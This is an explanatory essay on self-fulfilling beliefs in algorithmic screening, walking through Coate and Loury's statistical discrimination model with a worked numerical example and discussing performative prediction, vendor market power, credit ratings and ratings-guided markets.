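# Self-fulfilling beliefs in AI screening: can a few shared systems lock people into low investment?

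## How a belief about a group can make itself true

A self-fulfilling belief is one that becomes true because people act on it. In screening, a gatekeeper (whoever sets the rule for who gets a job, loan or school place) holds a belief about what share of a group is qualified. A gatekeeper who expects that share to be low may set a rule under which becoming qualified barely improves a person's chances. Members of the group then have little reason to study, train or keep up loan payments, so fewer of them do, and the gatekeeper's low expectation comes true.

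Economists have studied this mechanism since the early 1970s, mostly with human employers in mind. Algorithms now affect how societies distribute employment, housing, credit and education, as Patty and Penn (2022) note in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*. A vendor can sell one screening system to many institutions, so the company whose belief matters may be one the applicant has never heard of. The basic mechanism doesn't require computers and is easier to follow without them.

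### From a bank run to a theory of hiring

The sociologist Robert Merton named the idea in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He described a false belief about a situation that leads people to change their behaviour in a way that makes the belief true. His example was an invented bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and within two days the bank has failed. Anyone who spread the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that they were right, which Merton called a "reign of error".

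Merton applied the idea mainly to race in the United States. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that Black workers broke strikes and undercut wages. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers, shut out of the unions and of many other jobs, took work from employers whose staff were on strike. As evidence that exclusion had led to the strikebreaking, Merton pointed out that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries whose unions had since admitted Black members. This before-and-after comparison is loose, since a lot else changed in American industry over those decades, but it is the right kind of evidence because it shows what happened once the belief no longer determined who could join.

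Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, counts a belief as self-fulfilling only if a different belief would have produced a different reality. Merton also argued that white Americans thought Black children less able, gave them worse schools, and then cited their worse education as evidence. Biggs suspects that the belief was more of a rationalisation for hatred and fear. If so, correcting the belief alone would not have produced equal schools, and the case fails this test even though the harm was real.

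The economist Kenneth Arrow brought the idea into the theory of labour markets in 1973. In his model, as described in Fang and Moro's survey *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (2010), employers can see a worker's race for free, must pay to find out whether the worker is skilled, and start with a belief about how common skill is in each group. Competition leaves employers with no profit, so the cost of checking comes out of the wages of workers found to be skilled. Suppose a skilled worker produces 100 and a check costs 20. If 80% of a group is skilled, the employer pays for 1.25 checks per skilled worker found, and the wage is 75. If 40% is skilled, it takes 2.5 checks, and the wage is 50. A lower wage gives people less reason to acquire the skill, so fewer members of the group acquire it, as the employer expected.

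Fang and Moro point out that Arrow's version leaves it unclear why any unskilled worker would take the skilled job, since he earns nothing in it once the check is done. Most later work builds on a model published twenty years after Arrow's, in Coate and Loury's *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993). They kept pay equal for equal work and let access to the better job differ instead, because unequal pay for the same work flagrantly breaks the law and is fairly easy to detect, while unequal access to good jobs is more subtle. They built the model to study affirmative action, but its first half can be used on its own to explain how a stereotype sustains itself.

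### How this differs from bad measurement

Arrow's theory and Coate and Loury's are both theories of statistical discrimination. In such theories, a decision-maker uses group membership to estimate something unobserved about an individual, and therefore treats people from different groups differently. The decision-maker need not dislike either group. Edmund Phelps published another such theory in 1972, and writers often cite Phelps and Arrow together, but their theories explain inequality differently.

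In Phelps's model the groups differ from the start. An employer sees a test score, which equals the worker's true skill plus some random error, and makes the best possible guess at the skill behind it. That guess is a weighted average of the worker's own score and the average for the worker's group. The noisier the test, the less the score counts and the more the group average counts. Take two groups that both average 50, and suppose that the score gets a weight of 80% in one group and 50% in the other, where the test is noisier. A score of 70 then yields an estimate of 66 in the well-measured group and 60 in the badly measured one. A score of 30 yields 34 and 40. So, as Onuchic (2023) explains in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, high scorers from the badly measured group lose, low scorers from it gain, and the two groups' average pay comes out equal. (Phelps also considered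 a group whose average skill really is lower, but the model takes that difference as given.)

Noisy measurement can also reduce investment, meaning effort that makes a person truly more qualified. Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz showed this in 1983 by letting workers in a Phelps-style market choose how much to invest. Employers give a noisier score less weight, so extra skill raises the wage by less, and members of the badly measured group invest less. This resembles the Arrow story, but here better measurement would close the gap, because each level of noise leads to only one outcome. Coate and Loury assume a test that works equally well for both groups, and the groups can still end up investing different amounts. An AI system that is less accurate for some group therefore creates a Phelps problem, but its lower accuracy does not by itself show that anyone is in a self-fulfilling trap.

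### The model step by step

Coate and Loury imagine many identical employers and a larger population of workers. Each employer has ordinary jobs that anyone can do and better jobs that only qualified workers do well. The better jobs are worth more to workers.

Workers move first, deciding whether to become qualified before they know which employer they will meet. Each worker has a private cost of becoming qualified, which can represent the effort of working hard at school or learning good work habits. These costs vary from person to person, but their distribution is the same in both groups.

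Workers are then matched with employers at random. The employer sees the worker's group and a test result (the test could also be an interview or a trial period), but not whether the worker invested. Qualified workers tend to score higher, but a middling score could come from a qualified or an unqualified worker.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a worker with a given score is qualified depends on both the score and how common the employer thinks qualified people are in that worker's group. An employer who believes most of the group is qualified will tend to read a middling score as a good worker's bad day, but will put the same score down to luck if they believe most of the group is unqualified. The employer's best policy is to set a cutoff score, which is higher for the group they believe has a smaller share of qualified workers.

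Workers, finally, anticipate the cutoff when they decide whether to invest. Call the cutoff s. Let F_q(s) be the share of qualified people who score below it, and F_u(s) the share of unqualified people who do. A qualified person gets the better job with probability 1 − F_q(s) and an unqualified person with probability 1 − F_u(s). If the job is worth ω, then

return to investment = ω × [F_u(s) − F_q(s)].

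People invest if their cost is below this return, and otherwise do not. If G(c) is the share of people whose cost is at most c, the share who become qualified is G evaluated at the return. When that share equals the share the employer assumed in choosing the cutoff, there is a self-fulfilling equilibrium, in which the belief, the screening rule and the level of investment each follow from the others.

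The return to investing depends on how much it raises a person's chance of being accepted, not on how high that chance is. If the employer accepts everybody or nobody, investing makes no difference, so there is no reason to invest. As the cutoff moves from one extreme to the other, the return rises from zero, peaks somewhere in the middle and falls back to zero. So a low acceptance rate in a group is not by itself evidence of a weak incentive to invest, and raising the rate does not necessarily strengthen the incentive.

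Because the return has this humped shape, more than one belief about the group can make itself true. Each cutoff has a required share, which is the share of qualified people that would make it the employer's best choice, and an actual share, which is the share of people who would invest if they faced it. An equilibrium occurs where the two are equal. Coate and Loury prove that if the distributions of costs and scores are smooth and no one can qualify for free, a single cutoff at which the actual share exceeds the required share guarantees at least two equilibria with some investment. Such a cutoff must exist if the job is valuable enough to workers, or if a good hire is worth enough relative to the cost of a bad one. In another equilibrium, employers believe that no one in the group is qualified, so they give no one the better job and no one has a reason to invest.

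Inequality between groups then requires only that they be at different equilibria. The groups do not compete with each other in this model. Fang and Moro remark that they could just as well live on separate islands, and the favoured group would lose nothing if the other moved to the higher-investment equilibrium. By the same logic, a whole population can be stuck at low investment even when there is no favoured group.

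### A worked example

The following example uses made-up numbers and a simplified version of the model, also from Coate and Loury, in which the test has three possible results. A qualified applicant gets "pass" 40% of the time and "unclear" 60% of the time. An unqualified applicant gets "unclear" 20% of the time and "fail" 80% of the time. A pass therefore proves that the applicant is qualified and a fail proves that they are not, so the employer only has to decide what to do with unclear results. Under the strict rule, the employer rejects applicants with unclear results, and under the lenient rule, it accepts them.

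The job is worth 100 to a worker, and the cost of investing is spread evenly across workers from 0 to 100. If the return on investing is 40, the 40% of workers whose cost is below 40 will invest. An employer gains 1 by hiring a qualified worker and loses 5 by hiring an unqualified one.

| Per 100 applicants | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the job if qualified | 40% | 100% |
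| Chance of the job if unqualified | 0% | 20% |
| Return to investment | 40 | 80 |
| Applicants who become qualified | 40 | 80 |
| Unclear results from qualified applicants | 24 | 48 |
| Unclear results from unqualified applicants | 12 | 4 |
| Employer's gain or loss from accepting all unclear results | −36 | +28 |

Under the lenient rule, 80% of applicants qualify, and 48 of the 52 unclear results belong to qualified people. Accepting them earns 48 and loses 20, so the employer is right to be lenient. Under the strict rule, 40% qualify. Accepting the unclear results would earn 24 and lose 60, so the employer is right to be strict. If π is the share of applicants who are qualified, accepting unclear results earns 0.6π and loses 5 × 0.2 × (1 − π), so the employer breaks even at π = 0.625. Since 80% is well above this threshold and 40% is well below it, each outcome sustains itself.

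The strict outcome is a low-investment trap, meaning a self-fulfilling equilibrium with low investment when one with higher investment was also possible. Everyone does worse in the trap. The employer earns 16 per 100 applicants instead of 60. A worker with a cost of 10 invests under either rule, but expects 30 after costs instead of 90. Even a worker with a cost of 90, who would never invest, loses the 20% chance of being hired while unqualified. Two thirds of the people with unclear results in the trap are qualified. The employer rejects them without prejudice or miscalculation, because a bad hire costs so much that only odds of at least five to one that they are qualified would justify accepting them.

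The outcome a group reaches depends on the employer's initial belief. An employer who starts out thinking that 60% of a group is qualified will be strict, and will find that 40% are. An employer who starts at 65% will be lenient, and will find that 80% are. A five-point difference in the initial belief, whatever its source, therefore leads to a forty-point difference in the share who are qualified. Once the group has settled at 40%, small errors in the belief change nothing, because an employer who believes the share is 35% or 45% applies the same strict rule. At a third balance point, exactly 62.5%, the employer accepts a little over half of the unclear results, but the slightest error moves the group toward one of the other two outcomes. Coate and Loury consider unstable points like this an unlikely basis for lasting discrimination.

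The example also shows that the level of acceptance is a poor guide to the return to investment. Suppose a strict employer also hires half of all rejected applicants, chosen at random. A qualified person's chance rises from 40% to 70%, and an unqualified person's from 0% to 50%. Both have better prospects, but the return to investment falls from 40 to 20 percentage points because the lottery helps unqualified people more. Compared with the strict rule, the lenient rule also raises both chances, but it raises the qualified person's chance by more, and the return doubles.

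An employer with a small share of the jobs cannot break the trap alone. Suppose an employer with 1% of the jobs switches to the lenient rule while the rest stay strict. Workers do not know which employer they will meet, so their return from qualifying rises only from 40 to 40.4, and the share who qualify rises by less than half a percentage point. The lenient employer still loses about 35 per 100 applicants by accepting unclear results. Coate and Loury reach the same conclusion for their model in general. Even if every employer understood the mechanism, none could change the outcome alone. Employers would have to act together, or a government would have to step in.

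The economists' concept is wider than the sociologists'. Biggs requires the people involved to misunderstand what is happening, as depositors do when they think the bank was unsound from the start. Biggs would class a pattern that everyone understands with conventions such as driving on the left. Coate and Loury think misunderstanding is common in practice, since employers see a real difference between groups and attribute it to something innate. But the trap they describe can occur without it, so explaining the trap to employers would not be enough to end it.

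### What has to hold for a trap

A trap requires more than one equilibrium, and often there is only one. In the worked example, where a good hire is worth 1, the trap exists only if a bad hire costs between 2 and 12. Below 2, accepting unclear results pays even when only 40% are qualified, so the strict rule cannot last. Above 12, rejecting them pays even when 80% are qualified, so the lenient rule cannot last. That range is fairly wide, but it comes from invented numbers. Fang and Moro stress that multiple equilibria are not guaranteed and depend on the test and the distribution of investment costs. They also show how to construct cost distributions that produce them. The theory thus shows that traps are possible, but not how common they are. In a market with a single equilibrium, low investment may still be a serious problem, but a change of belief will not cure it.

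Two groups can settle at different equilibria only if the rule also treats them differently. An employer can do this openly by setting a separate cutoff for each group. A model with no field for race or sex can do it if other inputs act as proxies by carrying information about group membership. In *The Impact of Equal Opportunity on Statistical Discrimination*, Zhu (2023) extends the Coate and Loury model to allow for such inputs and notes that a decision rule blind to the group label can still take group into account through them. Deleting the label is therefore not enough to rule out a trap. But if the rule really applies one standard to everyone, and the groups have the same costs and face the same test, they will invest at the same rate.

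People must know the rule, or at least have a fair idea of how much being qualified improves their chances. In Coate and Loury's model, workers predict the cutoff correctly. Real applicants may never see it, and they respond to the return they expect from investing. If an employer quietly relaxes the rule, investment may not change because nobody has heard about it. A rumour that the system rejects "people like us" could depress investment even when the rule is lenient. When the scoring system is opaque, knowledge of the rule is probably the condition most often in doubt.

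Finally, a trap requires a test that detects investment, but only imperfectly. If the test detected nothing, qualified and unqualified people would have the same chances, and the return on investing would be zero under any rule. If it were perfect, the employer would have no unclear results to interpret, so the belief about the group would not matter. Most practical screening probably falls between these extremes, where the employer uses its belief about the group to interpret unclear scores.

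### Wrong beliefs and biased data

Two more familiar problems look much like a trap from outside. One is a belief that is plainly wrong. Suppose that 80% of a group would be qualified whatever rule the employer used, but the employer thinks that 40% are. An accurate count of the applicants would show that the employer is wrong, whereas in a trap it would confirm the 40%. Onuchic's survey treats models in which evaluators hold correct beliefs separately from a newer literature on mistaken ones. In one of the newer models, by Aislinn Bohren, Alex Imas and Michael Rosenberg (2019), each evaluator learns partly from the reports of earlier evaluators who may have been biased, so an error can pass from one to the next.

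The other problem is biased training data. A model learns from past records, which may misdescribe people, for instance if supervisors gave good workers from some group bad ratings. The model then learns that the group is worse than it is. Better records would fix this problem but not a trap, where the records are already right. Zhu's paper replaces the employer's hunch with a machine-learning prediction and assumes, in the main analysis, that the prediction is perfectly calibrated, meaning that among applicants given a 70% chance of being qualified, 70% are. The discriminatory equilibria still exist, and such a system would pass an audit that checks whether predictions match outcomes.

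Research on fair algorithms has mostly not looked for self-fulfilling beliefs. Patty and Penn observe that it typically takes people's traits as fixed and asks how to sort people fairly, whereas the theory of statistical discrimination often treats traits as something people choose in response to the sorting. Finding a trap requires different evidence from finding an error. Researchers have to change the rule, or find a place where it changed, and see whether the share of people who are qualified changes once they have had time to respond.

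These problems can also reinforce one another. A mistaken belief or a biased dataset can create the low starting point, and people's responses can then make the mistake accurate. In the worked example, an employer who wrongly puts a well-qualified group at 50% will adopt the strict rule. Once a new generation of workers has responded to that rule, the correct figure is 40%, and it is too late to fix the problem by correcting the original data.

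### What shared screening adds

In Coate and Loury's model, all employers hold the same belief and therefore apply the same rule. Coate and Loury justify this by having every employer draw workers from a common pool, and they say it would be interesting to study employers who start with different beliefs and workers who have some choice of where to go. A worker who knows of some lenient employers and can seek them out has a reason to invest that workers in the model lack. Shared software matters to the theory because it could make employers in a real market as uniform as the model assumes.

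Institutions can share screening in several ways. They may use the same model, which gives an applicant the same score everywhere. They may buy from the same vendor, which can adapt its product to each client, so the scores are similar but not identical. Or they may build separate models from the same data, as two lenders might from one credit file, so that a mistake in the file affects both. Researchers call all of these algorithmic monoculture, meaning that many decision-makers rely on the same or closely similar algorithms. Two employers who see the same score can still set different cutoffs, and the return to investment depends on both the score and the cutoff.

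To show that shared AI screening locks people into low investment, the evidence has to establish three separate claims.

The first claim is that shared systems reject the same people. At the extreme this produces systemic rejection, where every institution a person applies to turns them away. Because the claim is about decisions, application records can settle it without any information about how people behave afterwards. Rejecting the same people is serious in itself, but it does not establish a trap, since those people may go on investing as before. A trap does not strictly need it either. The trap in the worked example persists because all employers use the strict rule, and they could do so while making different mistakes about different people.

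The second claim is that people change their investments in response. They might not, if they do not know the rule or if they invest for other reasons. They might also respond to rejection by trying harder, or by gaming, which is effort that raises a person's score without making the person more qualified. A study showing that people change their CVs after a rejection therefore does not establish that they change their investments.

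The third claim is that investments change enough to confirm the system's belief. In the worked example, the strict rule pays off for the employer only if it lowers the share of qualified applicants from 80% to below 62.5%. If 70% still qualify, the employer loses money by rejecting applicants with unclear results, and an employer that checked how many qualify would have a reason to relax the rule.

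## Theory: what changes when one gatekeeper screens for much of the market

The number of jobs a strict rule governs partly determines whether it can lower the share of qualified applicants enough to justify the rule. An employer with few of the jobs cannot end the trap alone, because its own rule barely affects how many people qualify. It therefore takes the share of qualified applicants as given and adapts to it. The trap is a coordination failure because that share depends on all the employers' rules together, and nearly all the benefit of one employer's leniency goes to its competitors.

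When one gatekeeper screens for most of the jobs, its rule largely determines how many people qualify. If it is too pessimistic, it can make its pessimism come true even if no other gatekeeper shares it. But it also has more to gain from correcting the mistake, since it would collect most of the benefit. So in principle, concentration could make low-investment traps either easier to fall into or easier to leave.

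### Stable and optimal rules

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues proposed performative prediction, a framework for cases where a predictive model changes the population it makes predictions about. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reviews the work that followed. That work centers on two senses in which a rule can be the best available.

Write θ for a rule and D(θ) for the population that results once people have responded to it. Let Loss(θ, D) be the gatekeeper's average loss from using rule θ on population D. Then

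- a rule θ* is stable if θ = θ* minimises Loss(θ, D(θ*));
- a rule θ* is optimal if θ = θ* minimises Loss(θ, D(θ)).

A rule θ* is stable if no other rule would do better on the population θ* has produced, and optimal if no other rule would do better once the population has responded to that other rule. In the worked example, the strict and lenient rules are both stable. For a gatekeeper that controls all the jobs, only the lenient rule is optimal, since it earns 60 per 100 applicants and the strict rule earns 16.

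A gatekeeper can easily check whether its rule is stable. It collects data under that rule, works out the best rule for those data, and sees whether the new rule is any better than the current one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable rules to echo chambers, because the data collected under such a rule never give the gatekeeper a reason to change it. They know of no comparable check for optimality, since data on how people behave under one rule generally contain no information about how they would behave under another. A vendor that validates its product on current applicants, however carefully, is therefore testing for stability, not optimality.

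Stable and optimal rules sometimes coincide. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study several firms predicting the same outcome, as hedge funds do when they forecast a price that their own trades move. In their linear model, a higher forecast pushes the outcome down, and they prove that a set of rules is stable exactly when it is optimal. A trap requires the opposite response, where a lower forecast pushes the outcome down.

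### How far one firm can move people

A firm can only choose between populations if its rule has a noticeable effect on people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, offer a measure of that effect, mainly with digital platforms and competition law in mind. Let z(u) be the data describing person u now, and z_f(u) the data that would describe the same person if the firm took action f. The firm's performative power is

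P = the maximum, over the actions f open to the firm, of the average over people of E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)].

So P, the firm's performative power, is the largest average change it could cause by changing its algorithm. The researcher decides which features count and how to measure distance. For a trap, the relevant feature is whether a person is qualified. In the worked example, if everyone starts under the strict rule, a gatekeeper with a share s of the jobs has a P of 0.4s. Even if it controlled every job, at most 40% of people would change their decision.

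Hardt and colleagues then compare two ways of choosing a rule. A firm can train on data from some past period (they call this ex-ante optimisation), or it can take people's responses into account and steer them toward behaviour it prefers. They prove that

loss from training on past data ≤ loss from the optimal rule + 4LP,

where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in people's data. For a firm with little power, ordinary training is therefore close to the best it could do. The bound is only a ceiling, and a firm with considerable power may still gain nothing by steering.

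The paper also models a "mixture economy", in which many firms share the same objective and each person picks one at random. As the number of firms grows, a symmetric equilibrium approaches a stable rule. If the firms collude, their combined power equals a monopoly's and they choose an optimal rule. This is a more general form of the coordination failure in Coate and Loury's model, although the theorem doesn't establish which stable rule the small firms approach, and it could be a good one.

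Competition has a much stronger effect if people can choose who screens them. Hardt and colleagues analyse two firms offering perfect substitutes to people who go wherever they will do better. Both firms end up with the lowest threshold that does not lose money, and neither has any power left, because raising its threshold would only send people to the other firm. (In this part of the paper, people change only their features, not their true quality, so they are gaming the screen rather than investing.) But job applicants rarely choose an employer's screening vendor and often do not know who it is, so two vendors serving employers are probably closer to the random-choice economy than to this one.

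### Market shares in the worked example

The mixture economy matches workers with firms in the same way as the worked example, so the example can show roughly how large a gatekeeper can be and still count as "small". Suppose one gatekeeper screens for a share s of the jobs and each worker meets one employer at random.

In the good outcome, everyone is lenient and 80% of applicants qualify. Suppose the gatekeeper, whose share of the market is s, wrongly concludes that only 40% are qualified and turns strict. The return to investment falls from 80 to 80 − 40s, so the share who qualify falls to 0.8 − 0.4s. The strict rule pays only when that share is below 0.625, so the gatekeeper's results will confirm that strictness pays only if s is above 43.75%. A smaller gatekeeper would find too many qualified applicants to justify its rule. Other employers draw on the same pool, so once fewer than 62.5%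 qualify, strictness pays for them too. If they adopt it, the share falls to 40%.

Now start in the trap, with everyone strict, and let the gatekeeper turn lenient. The share who qualify rises to 0.4 + 0.4s. The gatekeeper hires every qualified applicant it meets, gaining 1 each time, and a fifth of the unqualified ones, losing 5 each time. It earns

(0.4 + 0.4s) − 5 × 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.4s) = −0.2 + 0.8s

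per applicant, against 0.16 if it stays strict. Leaving the trap pays only if s is above 45%.

| Gatekeeper's share of jobs | Share qualified if it alone is strict | Does that justify its strict rule? | Earnings per 100 applicants if it alone is lenient | Better than the 16 from staying strict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.6% | No | −19.2 | No |
| 33% | 66.7% | No | 6.7 | No |
| 50% | 60% | Yes | 20 | Yes |
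| 100% | 40% | Yes | 60 | Yes |

The one-third row, which describes three vendors of equal size, seems the most worrying. If one vendor is wrongly pessimistic, 67% of applicants still qualify, and the vendor could discover its error from an accurate count. If all three share the pessimism, perhaps because they trained on the same records, each finds that 40% are qualified, and none gains by changing its policy alone. Three vendors can therefore sustain a level of low investment that none of them could have created alone. Two would be enough to start it, since 53% qualify when two are strict, and the third would then do better by joining them. Two could also end it together, earning 33 per 100 applicants instead of 16. A regulator who only counted vendors would miss this, because the outcome depends on how similar their beliefs are.

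Even a vendor that screens for half the jobs would have difficulty leaving the trap. Its lenient rule raises the qualified share to 60%, short of the 62.5% needed for leniency to look right on current data. The vendor earns 20 per 100 applicants, more than the 16 it earned in the trap, but it would earn 24 by rejecting those same applicants when their results are unclear. If it retrained on its current data, it would go back to being strict. Its leniency produces enough qualified people to look right on current data only if it screens for more than 56.25% of jobs.

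The switch also lowers the vendor's earnings at first. The first applicants to meet the lenient rule decided whether to invest under the strict one, so only 40% are qualified, and the vendor loses 20 per 100 applicants instead of earning 16. A monopolist would more than make up that difference with the next cohort. A vendor with half the market gains only 4 per 100 applicants from each later cohort, so it would need nine later cohorts to break even.

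These thresholds come from invented numbers and change a lot when those numbers change. If a bad hire costs 3 instead of 5, a gatekeeper needs 75% of the jobs to make its pessimism self-fulfilling, but only 19% to profit from leaving the trap. If a bad hire costs 10, it needs only 8% to start the trap, but 80% to profit from leaving it. The worst case is therefore when hiring mistakes are expensive, because a fairly small gatekeeper can start a trap that only a near-monopolist would gain by ending.

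A vendor's share also has to be measured in the right market. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) distinguishes three cases: banks that compete for one population, banks that have their own customers but also watch what other banks do, and banks with completely isolated customers that want to use one common model. The calculation above applies to the first case, a single population. When applicants are in separate local markets, the vendor's share should be measured among the jobs a given person could realistically get. A vendor that screens for a tenth of a country's jobs might screen for most of the warehouse jobs around one town.

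### An employer who plans for the response

On a hopeful reading, these results suggest that a dominant gatekeeper would profit from ending the trap. *Learning in Reverse Causal Strategic Environments with Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (Somerstep, Sun and Ritov, 2024) explores this idea in Coate and Loury's model. It compares a reactive employer, who ends up at a stable hiring rule, with one who anticipates how workers will respond and picks an optimal rule. In game theory, the anticipating employer is called a Stackelberg leader, a player who moves first and knows how the other will follow.

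The first two theorems concern a single group of workers. Both assume that some cutoff score accepts qualified and unqualified workers at rates more than δ₁ apart. They also assume that every score is more than δ₂ times as likely for a qualified worker as for an unqualified one, so no score rules out that a worker is qualified. Theorem 3.1 covers markets where the wage is high enough that everyone would invest if the employer used that cutoff, and where the gain from a good hire is more than 1/(δ₁δ₂) times the loss from a bad one. Every optimal rule then yields a larger qualified share than every stable rule, and earns the employer at least 1 + δ₁ times as much. Theorem 3.2 drops the wage requirement and instead assumes that the employer loses very little from a bad hire. The qualified share is again larger under the optimal rule, but the employer's gain may be slight.

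The condition on the value of hires matters a great deal. If δ₁ is 0.5 and δ₂ is 0.1, a good hire must be worth more than twenty times what a bad one costs. In the worked example, a bad hire costs five times what a good one is worth, and a "fail" rules an applicant out, so neither theorem applies. The proof shows why stable rules do badly when good hires are so valuable. A reactive employer accepts nearly everyone as soon as a fair number of workers are qualified, and people who expect to be hired anyway have no reason to invest. With the figures above, fewer than a third of workers can be qualified at any stable rule. Somerstep and colleagues illustrate this with the extreme case where a bad hire costs nothing, so the employer accepts everybody and nobody qualifies. Investment is low there because the standard is too loose, and an employer who planned ahead would tighten it. This failure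 of incentives differs from one in which an employer rejects people because of a low opinion of their group.

Theorem 3.3, which is more relevant here, considers two groups with identical costs and test results, and an employer that gains as much from a good hire as it loses from a bad one. It assumes that at some cutoff the acceptance rates of qualified and unqualified people differ by more than 1 − ε, for a small ε, and that the job is valuable enough for everyone to invest at that cutoff. It also assumes a smoothness condition, with a constant c that can be small, which limits how fast the qualified share that would justify a cutoff changes as the cutoff moves. Under these assumptions, some pair of stable rules leaves the groups' qualified shares more than 1 − c apart. In the proof, nobody in one group invests and the employer hires none of them, while nearly everyone in the other group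 invests. Under any pair of optimal rules, the gap is less than ε.

Theorem 3.4 gives a similar result for low wages, under technical limits on the wage and on the curvature of the employer's earnings. Some pair of stable rules leaves a gap between the groups, but optimal rules leave none. A reactive employer takes each group's qualified share as given, so it has no reason to raise the lower one. When the groups are identical and don't affect each other, an employer who can choose the qualified share wants it high in both.

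Somerstep and colleagues conclude that rational employers should anticipate how workers will respond. Read alongside the work of Hardt and colleagues, that advice fits an employer whose rule most workers face, which is the only kind of employer in the model.

The simulations are less encouraging. In them, skill is a continuous quantity, and workers pay more the further they improve. Welfare means expected wages minus the cost of improving, whereas the theorems measure only the share of workers who are skilled. With flat wages, optimal rules still produced more qualified workers and higher earnings for the employer, but workers as a whole were better off under stable rules. This is probably because, as in the extreme case above, someone hired without having to train is better off than someone hired after paying for training.

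In a second set of simulations, competition between employers set the wages, and the value of hiring from one group could depend on how many people the employer hired from the other. Workers were again usually more skilled but worse off under optimal rules than under stable ones, although the gain in skill disappeared in some versions. Discrimination did not differ appreciably between the two kinds of rules. Somerstep and colleagues take this as a sign that the fairness result is brittle, which seems right. But they also made it harder for the minority to improve their skills in these runs, so some of the gap would exist whatever anyone believed. The simulations therefore do not isolate how much of a purely self-fulfilling gap would remain if the employer anticipated how workers would respond to its rules.

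### Whether a vendor would use its power

Unlike the employer in these models, a screening vendor sells predictions and hires nobody. In the worked example, employers gain 44 per 100 applicants if the trap ends, but a vendor receives that money only if it can charge for it. Clients may also set their own cutoffs, leaving the vendor in control of only part of the rule.

A vendor paid only for accuracy could have worse incentives than an employer. Hardt and colleagues point out that a firm with enough power can lower its prediction error by steering people toward more predictable behaviour. In the worked example, a monopoly vendor using the lenient rule misjudges 4 in every 100 applicants. If it rejected everyone, nobody would invest, so every applicant would be unqualified and the vendor would make no errors. No real vendor could sell such a system for long, because its clients would never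 fill a job, but accuracy alone is still a poor guide to which outcome a powerful vendor would choose.

A second doubt is that vendors may not know enough to steer. They usually train screening models on past records, which is the strategy that leads to stable rules. Steering requires experiments or an explicit model of how people respond. Somerstep and colleagues give a method for finding optimal rules, but it assumes that the employer knows exactly how workers will respond. They call the case where the employer doesn't know this an open problem.

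Ordinary experiments might mislead the vendor. Suppose the monopoly vendor in the trap tests a lenient rule, which accepts applicants with unclear results, on a random 5% of applicants. Workers decide whether to train long before they know which rule they will face, so the return to investment rises only from 40 to 42. The lenient rule loses about 33 per 100 applicants in the test, and the vendor concludes that the strict rule was right. To measure the full effect of leniency, it would have to relax the rule for a whole occupation or region, tell people about the change, and wait for them to respond.

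Workers would also have to believe that the gatekeeper will keep to its policy. Somerstep and colleagues assume that workers are fully aware of the employer's policy, but an optimal rule may depend on a promise that the gatekeeper would later want to break. The worked example shows this if a bad hire costs 14. A monopolist earns 24 per 100 applicants with the lenient rule and 16 with the strict one, so leniency is optimal. But once 80% have qualified, it would earn 32 by rejecting applicants with unclear results. Workers who expect this switch will invest only as much as the strict rule rewards, so the lenient outcome does not occur. A vendor that keeps its scoring secret would find it especially hard to make its promise credible.

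### Credit ratings as a precedent

Credit rating agencies are the closest existing parallel, because they have long sold predictions without lending any money themselves. *Feedback effects of credit ratings* (Manso, 2013) models an agency that cares only about accuracy and a firm whose interest payments rise when its rating falls. Higher payments lead the owners to give up on the firm sooner, which raises the risk of default that the rating is supposed to measure.

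There is one equilibrium when the firm's interest rate is fixed, but there can be several when the rate depends on its credit rating. The ratings are accurate in all of them, so an agency judged on accuracy has no reason to prefer one over another. In what Manso calls the soft equilibrium, the agency gives high ratings, interest is low and the firm is less likely to default. In the tough equilibrium, the agency gives low ratings and the firm defaults sooner. For one set of assumptions about cash flows, Manso calculates that bankruptcy costs consume about 10% of the value of the firm's assets in the tough equilibrium and almost nothing in the soft one.

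Manso breaks the tie by having the agency collect a small fee from the borrower for as long as the borrower survives, which leads the agency to choose the soft equilibrium among the accurate ones. This is surprising, given how often critics attack agencies for taking money from the firms they rate. The fee has to stay small compared with the agency's stake in its reputation, or the agency will inflate its ratings.

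Competition between agencies can help or hurt, depending on which rating the loan contract uses to set interest. If interest follows the lower of two ratings, only the tough equilibrium survives, because either agency can turn tough, push the firm toward default and make its rival's ratings wrong. If interest follows the higher rating, only the soft equilibrium survives. Manso cites a check of 50 such contracts, of which 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average. The same might hold for screening, where an employer could require applicants to pass two vendors' systems or accept those who pass either one.

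Credit ratings are only a partial parallel. A rating changes the interest costs of the firm that receives it, so the loop can operate for one borrower at a time, whatever the agency's market share. In Coate and Loury's model, by contrast, people respond to the rule they expect to face, so a gatekeeper must control many jobs for its rule to have much effect. Manso's work supports the narrower point that a prediction seller can be accurate and unbiased and still keep its subjects in the worse of two outcomes.

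### Shared ratings without any investment

A shared system can also sustain discrimination even when nobody changes how much they invest. Che, Kim and Zhong (2020), in *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets*, model an online market in which buyers choose sellers by their rating (good or bad) and their group. Each seller's true quality switches between high and low at random, at the same rate in both groups, so half of each group is high-quality at any time. After a sale, the rating system may correct an outdated rating, and it treats both groups alike.

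Suppose buyers start to favour good-rated sellers from group 1. Those sellers trade more often, so the system detects drops in their quality sooner. If the system corrects wrong ratings at twice the rate at which quality changes, 75% of good-rated sellers are high-quality; at eight times the rate, 90% are. A good rating therefore becomes a more reliable sign of quality in group 1, which justifies the buyers' preference. Extra attention to bad-rated sellers has the opposite effect. The system corrects the ratings of those who are actually high-quality, which lowers the average quality of the sellers still rated bad. Buyers then lose interest in them, and the groups end up equal. The discrimination therefore harms only good-rated sellers, which Che and colleagues compare to a glass ceiling.

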